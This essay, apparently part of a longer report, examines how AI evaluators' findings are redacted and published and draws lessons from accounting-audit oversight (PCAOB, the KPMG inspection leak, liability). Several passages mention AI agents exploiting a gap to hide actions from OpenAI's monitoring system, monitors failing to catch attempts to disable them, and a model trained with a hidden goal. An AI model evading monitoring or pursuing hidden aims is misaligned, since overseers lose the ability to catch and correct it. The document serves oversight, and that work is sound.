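Both problems concern details more than conclusions. A public report could state that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 attempts to disable it and that the developer had fixed the fault by March, without describing any of the attempts. Customers would learn a lot from this without the developer revealing much to competitors. A law could therefore let developers freely redact descriptions of methods but require strong reasons for redacting results.

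A security weakness usually needs to stay secret only until the developer has fixed it. The 30-day deadline in Illinois encourages developers to redact such findings, and the law does not require them to restore the text later. Security redactions could expire on a set date, after which the developer would have to publish the passage or justify a further delay to an official who had read the unredacted text.

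Companies may share less with auditors if the public will read the results, and this objection is harder to answer. Employees may choose their words more carefully, and lawyers may advise them to write less down. A developer that hires auditors voluntarily can also respond to an embarrassing report by hiring none the following year. If the audit is compulsory, the developer can't do that, but it can still be slow and unhelpful. The FRONTIER Act would address this by giving IVOs a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and by requiring them to report any material limit on their access. A developer would then have to weigh the embarrassment of a bad finding against that of a public statement that it had restricted its auditor's access. Auditors could also leave interview notes out of the published report.

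Publication also changes the auditor's incentives. When more people can read a report, someone is more likely to notice a mistake or cover-up, so q, the auditor's chance of exposure, rises. But an unfavorable report also hurts the client more when it is public, so p, the chance that the client dismisses the auditor, rises too. In the invented example of an auditor with a client worth 10 million and 30 million to lose, honesty paid if q exceeded 0.13. If publication raised p from 0.4 to 0.6, honesty would pay only if publication also raised q from 0.05 to more than 0.2, which a heavily redacted report might not do.

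If someone other than the developer chose the auditor, p would hardly rise, and publication would have almost no downside. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois act let the developer choose. In that case, the full copy for officials is probably more useful than the redacted copy for the public, because an official who can read the evidence behind a favourable conclusion has the best chance of catching an auditor who was too lenient.

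## Who controls what an AI evaluator may publish

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers before 2028, and the companies that signed the White House accord did not promise to publish their auditors' reports. For now, what the public learns from an AI evaluator depends mostly on the evaluator's contract with the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* describes contract language that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this restricts evaluators depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers everything the developer has not already published, an evaluator needs permission to report almost anything it learned from its special access.

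### Contract clauses on publication

Several kinds of clause affect what outsiders learn:

- A confidentiality clause defines what the evaluator must keep secret.
- A prior review clause lets the developer read a draft and comment on it.
- An approval clause lets the developer stop publication altogether.
- A delay clause makes the evaluator wait, usually so that the developer can fix a fault first.
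- A redaction clause lets the developer remove passages. It may cover anything non-public or only categories of information listed in advance.
- A disclosure clause lets the evaluator tell readers that the developer removed something and, in some contracts, whether it mattered.

Approval clauses can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, one of them critical, and concludes that evaluators find serious fault about 14% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Evaluators could reduce this problem by announcing each review when they start it, so that people notice if it never appears.

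A delay clause with no time limit can have nearly the same effect as a veto. Developers replace their models within months, and few people will read about the faults of a model that is no longer in use.

Disclosure clauses place little burden on developers and help readers a good deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states at the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a developer has removed part of the argument.

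### Why developers want confidentiality

An evaluator with deep access to one developer learns information that is valuable to competitors, and it may soon work at a competitor's office. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having a developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

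Leaks would be less likely if a colleague sat in when evaluators interviewed a developer's employees, but few employees will criticise their employer to an evaluator while a colleague is watching. Banning evaluators from working for more than one developer at a time would also reduce leaks. The ban would be easier to accept if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, because there are so few experienced evaluators that an organisation-wide ban would leave most developers without one.

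Evaluators can also protect secrets themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the METR team inside the company. This protects Anthropic, but fewer colleagues can check the team's draft for mistakes.

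Some information is both dangerous and valuable, such as details of what makes AI research faster. Anthropic has justified large redactions by arguing that these details could help other developers speed up too. The argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such information leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, the computing power used in a training run may reveal a developer's strategy, but an evaluator may need the figure to explain why it expects the next model to be much more capable.

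### Corrections, dangerous details and conclusions

When a developer asks for a change to an evaluator's draft, it may be correcting a fact, keeping a dangerous detail out of the published report, or trying to control the conclusion. Evaluators should accept corrections that turn out to be right and should usually agree to remove dangerous details, but they should not let the developer decide their conclusions.

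Evaluators and developers can correct each other's mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how its staff used the model. A developer that spots a similar mistake in an evaluator's draft should be able to point it out. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, so readers could see what had changed between them. Publishing both versions is a good safeguard against misuse of prior review.

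METR and Redwood Research found an example of a dangerous detail when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they discovered an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The public can learn that the exploit existed without learning the steps. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this, which is a good reason to keep the steps private for longer.

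A developer might try to control an evaluator's conclusion by insisting on softer wording. In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this" and relied partly on its own tests instead. If Anthropic had insisted that METR write that the evidence "could be strengthened", every fact in the review would have remained true, but readers would have thought much better of Anthropic's report.

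A developer can sometimes weaken a conclusion by redacting the evidence that supports it. Readers who see an alarming conclusion without that evidence may reasonably decide that the evaluator is overreacting. Redactions therefore need limits even when the evaluator fully controls its conclusions.

### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators, who he said should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". It proposed that developers and assessors agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Under this proposal,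 assessors would control their findings, but developers could protect sensitive information.

The open letter that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed that month asked for more. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

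These positions differ on who decides when the evaluator and the developer disagree. Amodei's "key findings" could exclude much of the evidence, and OpenAI's exception for sensitive information could be narrow or very broad, depending on who defines "sensitive". Anthropic admitted in September that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or "how they should report what they find", according to CNBC.

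In private negotiations, the companies offered evaluators less independence than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, three weeks after Amodei's essay. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The sources were anonymous and may have wanted to put pressure on the companies, but neither company fully denied the account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. Anthropic also confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, which does not rule out seeking them over parts.

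On 14 October METR published its own proposals. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

### The agreements that followed

The next day Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but can require redactions within narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that the two sides defined these categories in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

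Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits to evaluators. Clubic reports that architecture is excluded because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic decides when they do, and it might not recognise that a detail is relevant to an evaluator's question.

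METR's terms are the most generous of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. A trial period makes sense for an evaluator that has never handled such secrets. But Anthropic can block SecureBio's report while it decides whether to promote SecureBio, which gives SecureBio two reasons to soften its criticism. Anthropic could remove one of them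 by judging new evaluators only on how well they protect secrets and giving up its veto from the start.

OpenAI signed its four agreements a month later. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models sets a category of redactions in advance, which is better than letting OpenAI remove unwelcome passages later. But the category is far too broad, because some of the most serious risks come from internal models. A narrower clause could protect a model's name, design and exact scores while still letting Transluce report that a test for deception did not work on it.

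### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on the risks from its models. Its staff and METR could read an internal version, and the public got a redacted one. One section dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model would pursue aims its developer did not intend and cause a catastrophe. According to the contents list of the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it was wrong. The safeguards included systems that monitor how models behave inside the company.

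Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

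Jurkovic and colleagues had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR's review, readers of the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, since an example of a monitoring failure could help someone cause another. But together the omissions made Anthropic look better, and readers could not have discovered this on their own.

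METR disclosed at the start of its review that it had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. METR called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the draft. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording and clarity but also to improve part of its methodology.

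The statement makes the review much more useful because readers learn from it that the authors saw more than the public did, that this made them more worried, and that Anthropic did not remove any of their text. The authors disclosed this without publishing any confidential examples. Readers still have to trust METR's account, because Anthropic's veto also covered the opening statement. But the criticism in the rest of the review is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to get a flattering text.

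However, this good result does not justify the terms. Anthropic chose not to use its veto in October, when reporters were already asking about editorial control and a blocked review would have caused a scandal if discovered. It might choose differently when there is less press attention.

METR also depended on Anthropic's choice of evidence. Anthropic decided which of its records to include in the internal report, and then which parts of that report to make public. METR could compare the two versions but could not check the internal one against the underlying records, so it would not have known if Anthropic's staff had left out an embarrassing incident. The engagement began before the October agreement, and METR expects different terms in future.

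For its first review of this kind, in 2025, METR received and compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. It also saw the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Sharing the unredacted version takes the developer very little effort, since it already exists, and lets an evaluator judge whether the public version gives a fair impression.

### The redactions of November 2026

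METR had more access for its next report on Anthropic, but the report was far more heavily redacted. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw data on training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed researchers. They estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

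METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so extensively. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's text, includes METR's statement that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

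METR reported, for example, that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be the report's most alarming finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which thezvi regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outside experts therefore cannot check whether METR overlooked one.

METR admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Buck calls this problem evidence-laundering, and METR deserves credit for pointing it out in its own work.

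Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster, making the risks worse. He also said that METR was completely independent in reaching its conclusions, many of which matched his.

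Anthropic's willingness to publish these conclusions is weaker evidence of openness than it may seem, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. A better test would be whether Anthropic would publish a finding that it had ignored its own safety rules. Anthropic did let readers see a finding closer to that in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

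### Settling disputes over redactions

METR worked under four quite different sets of terms in the second half of 2026:

| METR's work | Developer's power over publication | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, with Redwood | The public gets only a broad summary, which OpenAI may redact | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| October review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic may veto the review or redact any part | It reported that there were none |
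| November report on AI research at Anthropic | Anthropic may redact anything non-public, but not the overall conclusions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether the findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | No veto; redactions only in narrow, agreed categories | Whether METR thinks they were justified |

OpenAI told Reuters in mid-October that evaluators can disclose whether the company made major redactions. The terms of the July and August monitoring test did not allow this, though METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future. OpenAI received a 61-page report, so the restriction did not stop it from fixing the faults, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the negative findings the summary includes.

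The easiest improvement is to agree on publication terms before anyone knows the results. At that point, a developer has to consider how a redaction rule would look to the public as well as how it might protect the company. Once a draft exists, the developer knows which paragraphs it wants removed. OpenAI already accepts the principle of agreeing in advance for scope and access, and there is no obvious reason to treat redactions differently. For example, a contract could allow thirty days to fix a security fault, with an extension only if the evaluator agrees that the fault is still dangerous.

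A published note of disagreement is also easy to provide, and METR's embedded team has the right to write one. But readers can't see the disputed passage, so they can't tell who is right, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to write a note at all. Notes would be more informative if the contract required one for every important redaction, stating which conclusion the missing evidence supported and whether seeing it would make a reader more or less worried. METR's October review included the second of these statements, which gave readers more information than an unexplained redaction would have.

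A neutral reviewer could settle disputes between a developer and an evaluator over what to publish. An investor writing in Financial Express suggests that someone with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm, while the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement stay on the record. In the November case, such a person could have asked whether a rougher version of the bottleneck analysis, with ranges in place of exact figures, would have helped a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar job to a government official for some reports, but a developer and an evaluator could appoint a reviewer by contract now. Neither side should be able to dismiss the reviewer without the other's agreement. The contract should also state what happens if the reviewer is slow. A sensible rule would be to keep disputed security details private until the reviewer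 decides, but to publish disputed commercial details after a few weeks even without a decision.

When some evidence must remain secret, the full report should go to someone with the power to act on it. Directors, such as those on the OpenAI board committee that will get Transluce's complete findings, can order changes quickly, but a finding that should delay a profitable product may give them a conflict of interest. A public authority doesn't have that conflict and can compare reports from several developers. No American authority has a general right to these reports yet, so a developer would have to agree to send them.

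Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge their work. This would suit the November report particularly well, because METR found the evidence hard to interpret. Anthropic could let a second team, with different donors and no part in the original study, read the redacted material and publish a page on whether it agrees. A few more people would know Anthropic's secrets, but the public would no longer have to rely on METR's judgement alone.

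## How auditors themselves are inspected and punished

A second team that read METR's redacted evidence would check one report on one developer. In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) check hundreds of financial audits every year. Congress created the PCAOB, a non-profit body, in 2002 after Enron's collapse. It registers firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, and can fine them or revoke their registration. AI evaluators have no such inspector, although California will be able to remove evaluators that break the rules from its register.

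### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy. For 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to the SEC (2026). An audit firm therefore can't threaten to take its fees to a more lenient inspector, as a certification body could with its accreditation body. But the PCAOB depends heavily on the SEC, which approves its levy and budget and appoints its board, and the SEC's leaders change with the government.

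The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. It picks most audits because they look risky and the rest at random, and the firm has no say in the choice, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*. In 2025 its inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms.

The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how inspectors review an audit. They read the auditor's working papers, which record its tests and reasoning, and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a problem, they discuss it with the firm and may then put it in writing, and the firm can reply. The PCAOB then decides whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If it did not, the audit appears in Part I.A of the inspection report. A firm's deficiency rate is the share of its inspected audits listed there.

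An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts were right. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can therefore catch an auditor who skipped a test much more easily than one who accepted a convincing forgery.

The public learns which audit firm did poor work but not for which clients, so investors can't tell whether a company they own shares in was poorly audited. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction within twelve months. This encourages firms to act quickly, but for up to a year their clients may rely on controls that the inspectors know are weak. Even so, the PCAOB publishes more than some of its counterparts. Canada's audit regulator began publishing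 reports on individual firms only in March 2026 (CPAB, 2026).

### Whether inspections have improved audits

Some governments long refused to let the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect audit firms in their countries, which gave researchers a comparison group. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors are stricter when inspectors may review their work.

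*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is weaker evidence that the audits themselves improved, because that trust may have been misplaced.

Deficiency rates are harder to interpret. The rate for the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and had more than doubled by 2022. It has since fallen sharply. The figures below come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

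| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the global networks | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

Because inspectors look for risky audits, these rates probably overstate how often audits in general are deficient. The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are, so a fall could mean that auditors improved, that inspectors became more lenient, or both.

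George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for twelve years, suspects that its recent inspections of the four largest audit firms were lenient. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the firms' deficiency rate to between 14% and 17% in 2025. It fell to 8%, and EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

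Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and can ask the board to change it, then ask the SEC to review the final findings before publication. This process is confidential. Kramer noticed that the board dated all four firms' reports on the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. He thinks the board or the SEC may have removed findings, though he admits this is speculation.

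The wider figures are inconclusive. Rates also fell steeply at smaller American firms, so favouritism towards the largest four can't fully explain the drop, though a general softening could. But the foreign members of the global networks did not improve, which is hard to explain if inspectors had become more lenient towards everyone. In Canada, the share of inspected files with significant findings fell only from 24% to 23%. In October the PCAOB's chairman said that its staff were still trying to identify what caused the results.

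### The PCAOB's position in 2026

Kramer's suspicion carries more weight because the PCAOB's position is insecure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the 2026 budget by 9.4% and roughly halved board members' pay. It also cut the enforcement unit's budget by 15%, according to Bloomberg's *SEC targets auditing bad actors with new enforcement team* (2026). In May the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to a Financial Times story quoted in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). In August it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

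The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, worked at EY for forty years before retiring in 2019. His chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also used to work there. Experience at a large firm is useful to an inspector, and nobody has shown that any of the three intervened in EY's report. But Kramer reasonably asks whether they stayed out of decisions about EY, and neither body has publicly answered.

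The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that somebody must restrain the PCAOB because it holds considerable power over audit firms and its levy works like a tax. That is a fair reason to supervise the budget, but it leaves open how investors could find out if the supervisor asked for milder inspections.

### The KPMG inspection leak

After several years of poor inspection results, KPMG tried to improve them by hiring people from the PCAOB, including Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader who joined KPMG in 2015. Prosecutors said that she gave KPMG confidential information before she left the PCAOB and later got a former colleague to send her the lists of KPMG audits due for inspection. Debevoise (2019) notes that the PCAOB employees who leaked information were seeking jobs at KPMG.

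The lists let KPMG staff revise the working papers of the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. Moreno reports in *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data* that KPMG's inspection results improved substantially, and that one partner used confidential information about a rival's inspection to win business. The leak gave KPMG no reason to improve its other audits, and the improved results misled investors who relied on them. Inspections, like the back-checks in Gujarat, encourage care in every audit only if auditors can't predict which ones will be checked.

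KPMG learned of the scheme from an internal source in February 2017 and told the regulators; the inspectors had not uncovered it. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered its auditors' cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

A jury convicted David Middendorf, KPMG's head of audit quality, and Jeffrey Wada of the PCAOB of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. An appeals court sent the case back for dismissal in December 2023, as King & Spalding recount. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, and after a 2022 ruling in another case, the government had conceded that it had not proved the inspection lists were property. Judges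 also threw out the convictions of Holder and three others, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

A law on AI auditing could avoid this outcome by making it a specific offence to leak or use inspection plans. It could also bar inspectors, for a year or two, from joining a firm they inspected, and let only a handful of people see the list of chosen audits before the day of the inspection. The waiting period is probably the most important measure, because Holder and her colleague could gain from leaking only while KPMG could offer them jobs.

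### Why penalties are often small or late

The PCAOB imposed its record fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm in April 2024. *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* (Ho, 2024) reports that more than 500 of the firm's staff had cheated on training exams since at least October 2017. The fine came at least six and a half years after the cheating began, although the cheating was easy to prove. Showing that an auditor used poor judgement about a client's accounts takes much longer.

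Scholl cites the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who faced a fine of $745,000. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that reporting a failure raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points. Even if an auditor who stayed silent were certain to be caught, the fine would exceed the expected loss from reporting only if the client's future fees were worth less than about $1.9 million. Lawsuits and lost customers can make silence more expensive, but a fine of this size does little by itself to deter it.

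Enforcement has also become less frequent. The SEC and PCAOB brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024, and penalties fell 66% to $17.9 million, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026). Respondents outside the United States accounted for 93% of that sum. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 PCAOB actions over audits before the board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterwards. In 2026, the SEC began building its own team to pursue auditors, which may offset some of the decline.

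Loss of licence is the most serious penalty, but regulators use it mainly against small firms. In May 2024 the SEC permanently suspended BF Borgers over failures in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 company filings. Closing one of the four largest firms would be far more disruptive, because together they audit about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Thousands of clients would need new auditors at once, and the remaining three firms would be unable to audit many of them because they already sold those clients consulting. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors, who had seen Arthur Andersen collapse three years earlier, accepted $456 million and deferred the prosecution.

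An audit firm that knows it is too important to close has less reason to fear being caught, and the same could be true of the few experienced AI evaluators. Regulators therefore need penalties that are harsher than a fine but short of closure. In 2024, China fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan (about $62 million) and suspended it for six months over its audits of Evergrande, and dozens of clients left. An AI regulator could also bar an evaluator from taking new clients for a year, or suspend the individuals who signed a bad report, which would directly punish the people who decided to go easy on the developer.

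### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that writes standards for AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Final government approval would give the standards legitimacy, while the non-profit could revise them faster than a public agency could. Until it exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are.

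The PCAOB's mandate covers audits of companies' accounts, not the safety of AI models. People could be confused about this because the PCAOB created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in its enforcement division in November 2026, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

Money should not be the main obstacle to inspecting AI auditors. The PCAOB's 2025 budget comes to roughly $500,000 for each audit it inspected, and that budget also paid for standards and enforcement. At the same rate, an overseer that reviewed twenty AI audits a year would cost $10 million annually, or less than $2 million for each of six frontier developers. A small body would cost more per audit, but even several times this amount would be minor for companies of their size. If a compulsory levy funded the overseer, fixing the rate for several years would make it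 harder for an unfriendly government to cut the inspectors' funding.

Staffing the overseer would be much harder. An inspector has to understand an evaluation well enough to notice what is missing, and most people with that skill work for evaluators or developers. Recruiting them would mean that inspectors review the work of friends and former colleagues, and would leave fewer people to do audits. The overseer could instead hire a small permanent staff with experience in nuclear safety, computer security or statistics, helped by academics who each review one or two audits a year. The permanent staff could judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the academics could advise on the quality of the tests. Pay would have to be high enough to keep people who could earn far more at a developer, so the PCAOB's recent pay cuts are a poor model.

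The PCAOB inspects audits without waiting for a company to fail, and it checks whether the auditor had enough evidence at the time. This partly answers the question of how to judge an auditor of catastrophic risk before a catastrophe has happened. An overseer of AI auditors could read METR's working papers and check whether its tests supported the statement that a risk was low, whether it followed up odd results, and whether it recorded what the developer refused to show. The overseer could also have someone rerun a sample of the tests.

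An evaluator with complete files could pass this inspection and still be wrong, if everyone was using the same weak test. The overseer could check for this by planting faults for evaluators to find. Medical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose contents the sender knows. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its internals or training data, failed. An overseer could run such exercises every year and publish each evaluator's results. A poor score would be a clear warning, though a good one would be only modest evidence of competence, since planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

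### Whether liability would improve auditors or drive them away

People who lose money or suffer harm after relying on an audit may sue the auditor, but courts have long limited these claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a balance sheet that accountants had certified for a rubber importer, which soon went bankrupt. New York's highest court held that the lender could sue the accountants for fraud but not for mere carelessness. The judges feared that one careless mistake could make an accountant liable to an unlimited number of strangers. Other courts have since allowed more claims, and in the PIP cases women with faulty implants won against an auditor they had never hired.

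The judges' fear applies strongly to AI. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 for an audit and faces a 1% chance of a $100 million claim. Its expected loss is $1 million, twice the fee, so an evaluator that could pay the claim would be wise to refuse the work. An evaluator with only $2 million to lose has an expected loss of $20,000 and might accept. Unlimited liability could therefore leave the work to evaluators that can't afford to compensate victims.

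Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody answers for the harm. The condition is important because protecting every licensed auditor would remove one of the few reasons auditors have to be careful after signing a contract. The field has few established practices, so the condition would be hard to apply at first. Courts could start with simple duties, such as following up on warning signs and reporting limits on access.

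If damages were capped at $5 million, the expected loss of the evaluator in the example would fall to $50,000, a tenth of its fee. The law could require every evaluator to carry insurance for that amount, so that even small ones could pay. Germany caps what a negligent auditor owes a listed client at €16 million but lifts the cap if the negligence was gross. An AI law could do the same and let victims as well as clients claim damages. Victims of a large accident would still have to recover most of their losses from the developer, which seems right because the developer built the model and earned far more from it than the auditor did.
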